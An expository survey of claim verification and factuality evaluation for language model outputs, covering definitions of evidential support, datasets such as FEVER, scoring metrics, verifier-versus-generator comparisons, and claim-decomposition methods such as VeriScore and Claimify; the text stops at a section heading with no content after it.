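# Checking language model outputs against evidence: claim verification and factuality evaluation

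## Claims, evidence and what it means for one to support the other

Claim verification is the task of deciding whether evidence supports a claim. In work on language models, the claim is a statement from a model's output, and the evidence is a document, a table, a database or a set of web pages. The verifier is the model or program that gives the verdict, though people do the same work by hand when they build test sets. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, so readers cannot identify false or unsupported statements by their style, and someone has to check each statement against a source. Factuality evaluation combines the verdicts on many claims to measure how far a model's answers agree with the facts.

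Many current verifiers are themselves language models. *Claim Verification in the Age of Large Language Models* (Dmonte, Oruche and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that retrieve evidence and then prompt or fine-tune a model to judge the claim. These systems rely on an older notion of support, and researchers have defined its limits in several ways.

### Claims and evidence

A claim is a declarative statement that can be true or false and that a reader can check on its own. Questions, commands and expressions of taste are not claims. *CoverBench* (Jacovi, Ambar and colleagues, 2024), a test set for verifiers, describes a claim as a falsifiable statement and converts question-and-answer pairs into that form. For example, the question "What is the capital of France?" with the answer "Paris" becomes "The capital of France is Paris."

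The harder condition to meet is that a statement can be checked on its own. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, give the example of a conversation about the Beatles' guitarist. "He was 25 years old" fails because a reader can't tell who "he" is. "George Harrison was 25 years old" also fails, though less obviously, because it doesn't say when. Adding "when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" fixes this. Rashkin and colleagues call the result a standalone proposition, a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once the time of speaking is known. The time matters because some clear claims are true at one time and false at another. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, give the example of a claim that Alice is the chief executive of Company X, and they attach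 a reference date to every claim in their test set for this reason.

Evidence is the text, table or database that the verifier checks the claim against. It may be fixed in advance, such as the article being summarized, or the system may have to retrieve it. The verdict depends on both the claim and the evidence, so the same claim may get a different verdict when checked against different evidence.

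### When evidence supports a claim

Evidence supports a claim when a reader would accept the claim on that evidence alone. *Defining Textual Entailment*, a 2018 philosophical article by Korman, Mack and colleagues, shows that a logical definition, which requires that the evidence cannot be true while the claim is false, is both too broad and too narrow. Under that definition, a text that contradicts itself would support every claim, and "There are Algerians in Paris" would not support "There are Algerians in France", because Paris could in principle come to belong to another country. Ordinary readers judge both cases the other way.

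Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini presented the first shared task on this relation in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop* (2005). They defined textual entailment as a relation between a text T and a hypothesis H that holds when people would typically infer H from T. They wanted one generic task to serve question answering, summarisation, information extraction and other applications that had each been handling the problem separately. Their data consisted of pairs of short news snippets, half labelled True and half False. A pair could be labelled True if the inference was very probable, even if it was not certain. For example, one text mentioned a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis was that he died in 1993. The annotators marked the pair True, although he could have been wounded in the shootout and died the next year. NIST's *7th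 Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011) gives the wording that later became standard, in which T entails H when people who read T would ordinarily conclude that H is "most likely true".

"Most likely" is too weak a standard. Korman and colleagues give the example of the text "John entered a million-ticket raffle" and the hypothesis that John lost. The hypothesis is almost certainly true, but the text does not rule out that he won. They therefore require that a reader would be justified in inferring the hypothesis itself, not merely that it is probable. The distinction matters for language models because they are good at producing likely continuations. A model that writes "John lost" from this text is very likely correct, but its source does not support the claim.

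The same article also describes support as relative to an audience, because readers differ in what they know. A chemist can infer from "Ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green" that FeSO4·7H2O is green, but most people cannot. The article also notes that further text can take support away. In the children's book *The Giving Tree*, one passage supports the claim that the tree was happy, but the next sentence is "But not really." A verifier can therefore read a passage correctly and still reach the wrong verdict if the passage was cut one sentence short.

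*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) turned the relation between two snippets into a search problem. The dataset, whose name is short for Fact Extraction and VERification, contains 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences, then altered many of them by paraphrasing, negating, swapping one entity or relation for another, or making the claim more general or more specific. In a separate round, annotators who had not seen the original sentence looked for evidence in the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages. They judged whether the sentences they selected, taken alone, gave strong reason to believe the claim true or stronger reason to believe it false. About 17% of the claims required combining evidence from several sentences.

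Rashkin and colleagues define the most explicit standard, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). Under AIS, a standalone proposition s is attributable to the evidence P that a system offers for it if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s". If a sentence depends on its context, annotators work out what it means there and test that meaning. They first read the output without the source and decide whether they understand it, because a visible source tempts them to fill gaps charitably. They then see the source and judge whether it supports all of the information in the output. They answer "no" even if only a small detail has changed or one piece of context is missing.

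Evidence must support every part of a claim, but it can do so by inference. A paragraph that gives Harrison's birth date as February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports the claim about his age, even though the reader has to subtract one date from the other. The human audit in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) applies much the same rule, requiring the evidence to state or clearly imply every part of a claim, including its names, dates, numbers and places.

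### Contradiction, silence and the two-way verdict

Evidence contradicts a claim when a reader who accepted the evidence would have to reject the claim. When the evidence neither supports nor contradicts it, the verdict is "not enough information". The verifier prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) illustrates the difference with a founding date. If the claim dates an organization's founding to 1850 and the evidence dates it to 1920, the evidence refutes the claim. If the evidence does not mention the founding, the verdict has to be "insufficient", however doubtful the claim looks. Without that rule, a naive judge treats omission as refutation and inflates the measured rate of false claims.

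People also find it hard to tell evidence that refutes a claim from evidence that is insufficient to judge it. Thorne and colleagues discuss the claim "Shakira is Canadian" alongside a sentence calling her a Colombian singer. Many readers would take the sentence as a refutation. Under the FEVER guidelines, the correct label is "not enough information", because a person can hold two citizenships and the sentence does not rule out that she is also Canadian. Some schemes add another verdict. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), for example, uses "conflicting evidence" when some passages support the claim, others refute it and nothing resolves the dispute.

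Much of the literature nevertheless uses two labels, usually by keeping "supported" and merging contradiction and "not enough information" into "unsupported". *TRUE* (2022), which converted eleven datasets to one format, did this to FEVER and several others. One of them, the dialogue dataset BEGIN, had distinguished contradictions, hallucinations, off-topic replies and generic replies, and *TRUE* labelled all four "inconsistent".

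The test set of Niwa and colleagues contains 1,738 checkable claims, of which the evidence supports 929, refutes 250 and leaves 559 undecided. A two-label scheme combines the refuted and undecided claims as "unsupported", a label that then covers 809 claims, or 47%. Anyone who reads "unsupported" as "false" will conclude that the models were wrong almost half the time, but among the claims that the evidence either supports or refutes, 21% are false.

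A two-way score would hide some of the verifier's errors in the same way. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tested three open models on scientific claims. Llama 3.1 answered "not enough evidence" for 61 of the 152 claims that the evidence contradicts, and a two-way score would count those answers as correct. It gave the same answer for 206 of the 858 supported claims, and those answers would still count as errors. Mistral tended towards acceptance, labelling 179 undecided claims as supported, compared with 35 for Qwen3.

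Someone who only wants to remove unsupported statements doesn't need a third label to separate contradicted statements from those the evidence doesn't address. Someone who wants to correct them does, because contradicting evidence often contains the right value. A verifier may also label a statement "unsupported" because it searched poorly or misread the evidence. In the audit for *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, annotators confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels from VeriScore, an automatic factuality scorer, but only 65% of its "unsupported" labels. With Wikipedia as the evidence, the figures were 76% and 78%, so the imbalance is specific to particular combinations of verifier and evidence.

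### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness, also called grounding, means that an output agrees with the evidence it was meant to be based on, while factuality means that it agrees with the facts of the world. In *Mycelium*, a study of how benchmarks define hallucination, Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out that an output can have either property without the other.

A source can support a false claim. Korman and colleagues give the example of the text "The moon is made of green cheese". A reader can properly infer from it that the moon is made of cheese, without having to believe either sentence. Similarly, when a verifier checks a summary against an out-of-date web page or a mistaken report, the summary will pass if it accurately repeats the source's mistake.

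The opposite case comes from Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. A BBC article reported that the Conservatives had chosen Zac Goldsmith as their candidate for mayor of London. One machine summary placed the contest in 2016, which was correct, but the article did not give the year. That detail is true and unfaithful. (The rest of the summary was plainly wrong: it had a "Zac Goldwin" seeking the Labour candidacy.)

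Researchers first had to take a position on such cases when they studied summaries. Maynez and colleagues had annotators examine 500 articles with summaries from four systems, and more than 70% of the summaries contained material that the article did not support. They separated intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent what is in the article, from extrinsic ones, which add something from outside it. Over 90% of the extrinsic ones were erroneous. Yet 77% of the summaries written by BBC journalists also contained unsupported material, presumably because the journalists knew things that were not in the article. Unsupported material can therefore come from a writer's knowledge as well as from invention.

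Maynez and colleagues concluded that a summary may add outside facts if they are correct and improve the summary. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) is stricter. It calls a summary "accurate but inconsistent" if it includes true background information missing from the document, and holds that a consistency checker should flag it. *TRUE* justifies the stricter standard on the grounds that whether something is true of the world depends on what the judge knows and believes, while agreement with a given text is better defined. Rashkin and colleagues likewise leave the trustworthiness of the source to a separate assessment.

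Automatic checks worked poorly at first. Attempts between 2019 and 2020 used entailment classifiers, which are models trained to label sentence pairs, and in one test these scored 52% on a two-way choice. Laban and colleagues did much better by comparing single sentences instead of whole documents. Terms from that period still cause confusion, since *TRUE* uses "consistent", "grounded", "faithful" and "factual" interchangeably. The safest way to tell what a paper's factuality score means is to check what evidence the verifier received.

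### Claims that language models wrote

FEVER's claims were short, averaging 9.4 tokens (words or punctuation marks), and each came without context. People also chose which claims to falsify and how, so the errors were ones that people thought of.

Before anyone can check a language model's claims, someone has to extract them from its answer. Niwa and colleagues took 170 answers to 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, and extracted an average of 11.3 claims per answer. No fact-checker had published a verdict on these claims, so three annotators checked each one from scratch, at about $7.50 per claim. About 9% were opinions or other statements with nothing to check. The annotators labelled another 29% "not enough information", even though they had an average of more than nine candidate pages per claim. The error rate was one in five, but the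 answers came from models of 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so that rate does not describe the models of late 2026.

The answer surrounding a claim can also affect the verifier's label. Niwa and colleagues gave LLM-jp-4, an open Japanese model, each claim with the passage that decides it, and the model labelled 54% of the claims supported. When they added the question and the full answer, the figure rose to 93%, although the prompt told the model to judge only the claim. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 lost far less accuracy. A test built from isolated sentences would not have revealed this weakness.

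### Scoring a verifier

To score a verifier, researchers compare its verdicts with human labels. With two labels there are four possible outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a supported claim that the verifier accepts, and a false negative (FN) is a supported claim that it rejects. A true negative (TN) is an unsupported claim that it rejects, and a false positive (FP) is an unsupported claim that it accepts. The usual measures follow from these counts:

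- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of accepted claims that deserve acceptance
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of supported claims that the verifier accepts
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
- Macro-F1 = the sum of the F1 scores for each verdict, divided by the number of verdicts
- Balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

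Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores computed with each verdict in turn as the positive class, so it extends directly to three labels. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on supported claims and on unsupported claims.

Suppose the evidence supports 90 of 100 claims and a verifier accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 90%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported claims (100%) and on unsupported claims (0%), is 50%, which is what random guessing would achieve on average. For the verdict "supported", precision is 0.90 and recall is 1, so F1 is about 0.95. For "unsupported", recall is 0 and precision is undefined because the verifier never gives that verdict, so F1 is set to 0 by convention. The macro-F1, the mean of the two F1 scores, is about 0.47.

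Now take a second verifier, which accepts 81 of the 90 supported claims and rejects 8 of the 10 unsupported ones.

| | Accepts everything | Second verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 89% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 85% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.76 |

The useless verifier ranks first on plain accuracy. Even the second verifier labels 17 claims "unsupported" and is right about only 8 of them, a precision of 47% on that verdict. Unsupported claims are rare here, so even a low error rate on the other 90 claims produces 9 false alarms.

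Laban and colleagues chose balanced accuracy because the share of consistent summaries ranged from about 6% to 91% across their six datasets, and a verifier that always gives the same answer scores 50% on every dataset by this measure. Jacovi and colleagues report macro-F1, as do Niwa and colleagues. Six models given only the claim and the deciding passage scored between 0.69 and 0.77 on Niwa and colleagues' three-way labels, where random guessing scores 0.31.

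Macro-F1 depends on the proportion of supported claims in a dataset, so it is a poor basis for ranking verifiers tested on datasets where that proportion differs. If the second verifier keeps the same accuracy on each kind of claim but is tested on 50 supported and 50 unsupported claims, its macro-F1 rises from 0.76 to 0.85, while its balanced accuracy stays at 85%.

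## How checking a claim differs from answering a question

In question answering, a grader compares a model's answer with a reference answer that someone prepared in advance. Claim verification uses evidence instead of a reference answer, so a verifier can check a reply to a question that nobody has answered before. Researchers need human labels only to test the verifier.

| | Question answering | Claim verification |
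|---|---|---|
| Given | A question, sometimes with documents | A claim and evidence |
| To produce | An answer, often in free text | One of two or three verdicts |
| Success by guessing | Near zero for free text, 1 in k with k options | 1 in 2 with two verdicts, 1 in 3 with three |
| Grading | Comparison with a reference answer | Comparison with a human label for the pair |

A model that guesses the final score of a basketball game will almost never be right, but a verifier that guesses whether a stated score is correct will be right about half the time. An accuracy of 60% can therefore be good for answering hard questions but poor for checking claims.

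Multiple-choice questions fall between the two tasks because the model only has to recognise the right answer in a list. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick an option without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with ten options per question, where guessing gives 10%. True and false claims can also differ in wording, which would let a verifier beat chance without using the evidence. Jacovi and colleagues favoured claims for their test set that models had misjudged when shown only the claim.

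### Verifiers that match a reference answer

Some programs that developers call verifiers are really graders for question answering. They take a question, a response and a reference answer, and check whether the response agrees with the reference. Developers use them in reinforcement learning to reward a model for correct answers.

*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested programs that grade responses against a reference answer. It used 3,989 advanced questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, each paired with one model's response. In one physics item, the reference gives a particle's path as y = (2/3)x − 20/3 and the response gives x = (3/2)y + 10. The grader should accept the response because both equations describe the same line. A specially trained verifier and a general model both reached the best overall accuracy, about 91%. A grader that rejected every response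 would have scored 55%. The trained verifier was strict. In one setting it accepted only 54% of the correct mathematics responses, while a smaller general model accepted 92% of them but was less accurate overall.

A reference answer makes grading much easier. Chandak and colleagues had the model DeepSeek-V3 grade answers to competition mathematics problems. Its agreement with the true grades was 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But checking a response directly is sometimes easier than matching it to a reference. If a question asks for any graph that contains a cycle, a correct response may look nothing like the reference, but it is simple to check whether it contains a cycle.

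A model may also ignore the reference answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced reference answers with wrong ones and asked LLM judges (general language models prompted to act as graders) to grade strictly against the replacements. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what guessing would give. Across the judges, the worst errors were rejections of responses that matched the replacement. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement was the answer the judge would have given, which suggests that the judges could follow the instructions but relied on their own knowledge when it conflicted with the reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so the problem is much smaller in at least one newer model. The same behavior would undermine claim verification, because a verifier that relies on memory answers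 the question again instead of checking the claim against the evidence.

### Turning questions and answers into claims

In *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018) automatically converted question-answer pairs into claims. For example, "Who called Taylor?" and "Liz" became "Liz called Taylor". They then paired each claim with the passage the question was about. If the answer is correct, the passage should support the claim.

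Converting a question and its answer into a statement is difficult. For "Where does Jim go to buy groceries?" and "Trader Joe's", the system has to work out that "where" belongs with "go" and not "buy", and then add the preposition "to". A system of grammatical rules produced "Madonna was born in August 16, 1958", which is clumsy but keeps the right meaning. A neural network got that sentence right, but when given a question about when Johnson crashed into a wall, it produced "Johnson shot into the wall halfway through the race". A verifier that receives this sentence will check a different claim from the one in the original question and answer.

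In *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021) checked answers by rewriting each question and answer as a claim. Their system also rewrote the sentence containing the answer so that it made sense alone, then passed the claim and the sentence to an entailment classifier. An error in writing the claim can hide a wrong answer. When asked how old the vice president of the United States was, a model answered "Mike Pence", and the system turned this into "Mike Pence is the vice president of the United States", which was true at the time even though the answer was wrong. The two rewriting steps caused only 18 of the 300 verifier errors that the researchers examined.

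The same study found correct answers that the evidence did not support. When asked who plays the bad guy in the series *The Good Place*, the model correctly answered Ted Danson. The sentence it relied on stated that Danson plays Michael, who introduces the heroine to a heaven-like utopia, but not that Michael is the villain. The verifier was right to reject the claim as unsupported, but scoring against the answer key counts the rejection as an error. On two of the datasets, 65 of the 200 apparent errors were of this kind.

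Converting question-answer pairs into claims also provides false claims for testing verifiers. Many question-answering datasets contain only correct answers, so Jacovi and colleagues had three language models answer the questions and kept the wrong answers to turn into false claims. They counted an answer as wrong only if it differed from the reference answer according to both a text comparison and an LLM judge. These claims contain mistakes that models actually make, unlike the errors that FEVER's annotators introduced by hand.

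However, an answer can differ from the reference and still be correct. "Branson" and "Branson, Missouri" are both acceptable names for the same town. A wrong answer also doesn't always produce a claim that the evidence contradicts. Demszky and colleagues therefore label their converted claims only as supported or not supported. They also show that a text can contradict a claim without answering the corresponding question. In their example, "The score was negative" doesn't answer "What was the exact score?", but it contradicts the claim that the score was 10.

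### The case for a higher standard

Jacovi and colleagues argue that verifiers can and should meet a higher standard than the models that answer the original questions, because a verifier only has to choose between two labels for a given statement in a well-defined context, while the answering model has to produce the statement.

A short calculation supports the claim that verifiers can do better. Suppose that each question has one right answer and that a model answers correctly with probability p. To check a proposed answer, the model could answer the question afresh and accept the proposal only if the two answers agree. It would accept a right proposal with probability p. It would accept a wrong one only if it made the same mistake. Let m be the probability that, when the model is wrong, its answer matches the wrong proposal. Then:

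Balanced accuracy = ½ × [p + 1 − (1 − p)m]

The model's balanced accuracy is p if it always repeats the proposed mistake (m = 1) and (1 + p)/2 if it never does (m = 0). A model that answers half of the questions correctly can therefore score between 50% and 75% as a verifier with no special skill at checking. This assumes that wrong proposals are no more common on questions the model finds hard. If they are more common there, its balanced accuracy can be lower.

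A verifier with 70% accuracy is not necessarily better at checking than a model with 50% accuracy is at answering, because the verifier may just be answering the question again. A balanced accuracy above (1 + p)/2, where p is the accuracy at answering, is better evidence that checking is easier.

Whether verifiers should meet a higher standard depends on how people use their verdicts. Suppose the 100 claims in the earlier scoring example are a model's answers, 90 of them right. The second verifier's accuracy is 89%, slightly below the model's own 90%. But 81 of the 83 answers it accepts are right (about 98%), so it is useful as a filter. It is less useful to someone who rewrites every rejected answer, because 9 of the 17 rejected answers were right.

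Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the improvement among accepted answers the "verifier gain". It equals the verifier's precision minus the answering model's accuracy, or about 8 percentage points in this example. The gain is positive whenever the verifier accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, use a stricter test that requires a verifier to be right more often than if it always gave the more common verdict. When 10% of answers are wrong, it must be more than 90% accurate. The verifier in the example fails that test, although it catches 8 of the 10 wrong answers. The stricter test suits a user for whom a false alarm is as bad as a missed error.

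### Twelve clinical trials

The work needed to check a claim also depends on the claim's content. Suppose the evidence consists of reports on 12 clinical trials of a drug, and a model has made three claims about them.

| Claim | Reading needed to support it | Reading needed to refute it |
|---|---|---|
| At least one trial found a benefit | One trial that found a benefit | All twelve |
| No trial found harm | All twelve | One trial that found harm |
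| Exactly seven trials found a benefit | All twelve | At least six |

The verifier needs to read only one report to confirm that at least one trial found a benefit, if it knows which one to read. An answer that names the trial therefore makes the check much easier. To confirm that no trial found harm, the verifier has to read every report. If one report leaves out side effects and none of the others mentions harm, the verdict should be "not enough information".

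To confirm that exactly seven of twelve trials found a benefit, the verifier has to count them, which means answering "How many trials found a benefit?" A list of the seven would help, but the verifier would still have to read the other five in case the list missed one. The verifier can sometimes refute the claim before reading all twelve, because once it finds six trials without a benefit, at most six others could have found one.

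Checking an answer can be far easier than finding one. Solving a large Sudoku can take a very long search, but anyone can check a completed grid quickly. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from using a verifier on Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than on questions that test knowledge. Without a source, a model needs much the same knowledge to check a remembered fact as to state it.

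### What experiments show

Early results gave little reason to trust models as checkers. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) tested how often a model's verdicts agreed with its own answers. A model that always answered "correct" would have seemed perfectly consistent, so some tests also asked for deliberately wrong answers, and others had the model choose between two options in random order. Guessing would then give 50%. GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time on average, 95% on factual questions and 62% on an arithmetic puzzle. These figures measure agreement, not accuracy, since a model can give a wrong answer and then confirm it. They also come from models now more than three years old.

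*Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (Jullien, Xu and colleagues, 2025) seems to show the opposite. Four models decided whether statements followed from clinical descriptions, and a verifier then checked each answer. The paper reports that verifier accuracy often exceeded 70% even where the answering model's accuracy was below 50%, and concludes that models recognise invalid reasoning more reliably than they produce valid reasoning.

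The study's figures do not support this. Final answering accuracy was below 50% in eight of the combinations of model, task and setting that included a verifier. The verifier's accuracy reached 70% in only one of these. In every combination, the verifier's accuracy equaled the answering model's accuracy before any corrections. A verifier that approved every answer would produce this pattern, because it would be right whenever the answer was right. In one case both figures were 19.7%, and a verifier that rejected everything would have scored about 80%. The test also had only 80 items, so it is weak evidence that checking is easier.

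Davidson and colleagues trained eight small and medium-sized open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce the answer themselves. At some stages they verified statements with accuracy well above chance while producing almost no correct answers.

The same researchers found a similar gap when they tested GPT-5.4 on the scores of professional basketball games from around 2013. Asked directly, the model gave the right score 50% of the time. When given a score to check, it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones, a balanced accuracy of 84%. If it had checked each score by answering the question again and comparing, its balanced accuracy would have been at most about 75%, so the model could recognise some scores that it could not reliably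 recall. The difficulty of such a test depends on the false alternatives, since "The capital of France is Banana" is easier to reject than "The capital of France is London".

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) shows that a model can learn to check answers without being able to produce them. In its experiments, models learned to verify Hamiltonian cycles accurately but could not generate them. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start.

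The experiments on facts tested memory, though, and a verifier that works from memory may accept outdated claims when facts change. After Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a new answer to a question, the models gave the new answer when asked but often still accepted the old one. In claim verification, the evidence can settle which answer is current if it is up to date and the verifier follows it.

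### When the verifier shares the answering model's errors

A verifier adds nothing if it accepts wrong answers as readily as right ones. This may happen when it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answers, and measuring its accuracy on other models' answers won't detect it. Lu and colleagues studied this with 37 open models, which solved problems and judged solutions without outside evidence. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model of a different family check them. The more closely a verifier's own solutions resembled those it judged, the more often it accepted wrong ones.

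Part of the reason is that newer reasoning models already check their work as they write, which leaves few errors for a further check by the same model to find. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

Asking the verifier to work out its own answer first helps only if that answer is right. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that this method helped verifiers catch many more wrong answers when they knew the right one. When a verifier's own answer was wrong, it judged responses against that answer and could reject correct ones.

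Choosing a verifier from another developer reduces the overlap in errors but does not remove it. Davidson and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 with Google's Gemini 3 Flash on historical stock market prices. Both model families were more than 90% accurate, but their errors coincided more than twice as often as expected by chance. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

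Evidence can make a verifier useful even when it is closely related to the model that gave the answer. If the answering model misremembered a date, a second copy of the model can correct the mistake by reading a document that contains the date. Evidence helps less when the answering model misread its source. If it took a figure from the wrong row of a table, a copy given the same table may make the same mistake.

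## Splitting an answer into claims that can be checked

A language model's answer usually mixes claims with opinions, advice and linking phrases. Many systems prompt a language model to extract the claims, a step researchers call decomposition. The verifier checks only the extracted claims, so it misses any false statement that this step leaves out.

### The steps on one sentence

Suppose a user asks who Marie Curie was, and the answer includes the sentence "Born in Warsaw, she won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911, an inspiring record." A splitter, the program that extracts the claims, has four things to do:

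1. Select the sentences that state facts. This sentence does, so it stays. "You should read a biography of her" is advice, so it goes.
2. Drop opinions inside the sentences that remain. No evidence can settle whether the record is inspiring.
3. Replace pronouns and vague references, so that "she" becomes "Marie Curie". This is decontextualisation, which means rewriting a claim so that a reader can understand it without the text around it.
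4. Split what is left and remove duplicates. If a later sentence calls Curie a native of Warsaw, the splitter keeps only one claim about her birthplace.

The result is three claims:

- Marie Curie was born in Warsaw.
- Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903.
- Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911.

The split can go wrong in several ways.

| Fault | Example | Consequence |
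|---|---|---|
| Too coarse | "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won Nobel Prizes in Physics in 1903 and in Chemistry in 1911." | The verdict can't show which part is wrong |
| Too fine | "Marie Curie was born." "Marie Curie won a prize." "1903 is a year." | Trivial claims pass and hide the errors |
| Loses its subject | "She was born in Warsaw." | Evidence about another woman could support it |

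Suppose the answer had wrongly dated the Chemistry prize to 1910. With the three-claim split, the evidence supports two of the three claims, and the verdicts show where the mistake is. The coarse split gives a single unsupported claim. If the splitter adds five trivial claims to the original three, the evidence supports seven of the eight, and the same answer looks more accurate.

A coarse claim can also pass when it should fail. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) includes multi-part claims that the verifier accepted on partial evidence. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes the same failure in a small trained verifier, where strong support for two of a sentence's three statements can outweigh a contradiction of the third. Its remedy is to check each part separately, reject the sentence if the evidence refutes any part, and accept it only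 if the evidence supports every part. A majority vote of the parts would have accepted the Curie sentence despite its wrong date.

### VeriScore: extracting only what evidence can settle

FActScore and SAFE, two earlier factuality scorers, split everything in an answer into claims, including opinions and hypothetical examples. A model could lose marks for a statement that was never meant as fact. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims. In its definition, a verifiable claim describes a single event or state and includes all the details, such as time and place, that a reader needs to identify what it is about. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." counts as one claim, although a finer split could separate the founding, the year and the place.

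VeriScore extracts claims from an answer one sentence at a time. The prompt has the user's question at the top and marks the current sentence, with up to three sentences before it and one after it. The model uses this context to replace pronouns as it extracts the claims, so VeriScore doesn't need a separate rewriting step. Worked examples in the prompt show the model what to extract, and it ignores advice, fiction and subjective opinions. If a sentence contains nothing to check, the model returns "No verifiable claim".

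Three annotators compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's on 120 items and chose the list with more verifiable and less unverifiable content. They preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements, or 93%. They complained that SAFE split sentences too finely. For example, it turned one sentence into separate claims that Longwood House is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world. To save time and money, the researchers left out SAFE's final filter, which discards claims not worth checking, so the comparison probably favours VeriScore.

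The number of claims VeriScore extracts also varies with the type of text. It extracted an average of 2.31 claims per sentence from GPT-4's continuations of non-fiction books, 2.08 from its biographies and 0.03 from its creative stories. A splitter that extracted every claim would have led to searches for evidence about the stories' fictional events.

VeriScore is still in use. *VeriFastScore* (2025) builds a faster scorer on the same definition of a verifiable claim, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

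### Claimify: what to do with ambiguous sentences

Some factual sentences have more than one possible meaning. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduced Claimify, a Microsoft method designed to settle the meaning of a sentence before splitting it into claims. It has three stages, each with its own prompt.

In the selection stage, a model decides whether the sentence contains anything verifiable and removes the parts that can't be verified. For example, if a sentence says that a neutron star reaches "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, the model removes "mind blowing" and keeps the figure.

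In the disambiguation stage, the model checks for referential ambiguity, where a word or phrase such as "they" or "next year" could refer to several things, and structural ambiguity, where the grammar allows several readings. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies benefited in both areas, or that each benefited in one. The model then assesses whether a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning, given the question and the surrounding text. They would agree if the text explains that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use, but not if it only calls both companies "environmental pioneers". When the model finds that readers would probably not agree, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear.

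When a splitter guesses what an ambiguous sentence means, it can create an error that the answer did not contain. For example, "Marie and Pierre Curie won Nobel Prizes in Physics and Chemistry" leaves unclear who won which prize. A splitter that assigns both prizes to both people produces the false claim that Pierre won the Chemistry prize, which the writer may not have meant.

In the decomposition stage, the model splits the clarified sentence into claims and puts details inferred from the context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets show readers which details are less reliable than the sentence's own words.

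Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with VeriScore, SAFE and DnD, which uses one prompt to split text into claims and make each claim understandable without its context. All four methods used GPT-4o on the same 396 answers (6,490 sentences) from Microsoft's Bing Chat.

| | Claimify | VeriScore | SAFE | DnD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims extracted | 12,533 | 7,475 | 24,185 | 29,036 |
| Claims that follow from the answer and question | 99.0% | 99.2% | 96.6% | 89.1% |
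| Verifiable details captured | 87.6% | 56.1% | 87.4% | 92.2% |
| Unverifiable details left out | 88.8% | 96.9% | 26.2% | 19.5% |

VeriScore's claims contain very little that is unverifiable, but they omit 44% of the details a verifier could have checked. These omissions matter most to someone who wants to find every error in an answer. SAFE and DnD capture most of the details but also keep most of the opinions. Claimify does well at both capturing details and leaving out opinions, but the test favoured it slightly because the coverage figures exclude sentences it had rejected as ambiguous, along with the clear statements in them. Together with fragments and other invalid sentences, the excluded sentences made up 9% of the total.

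### How much context to add

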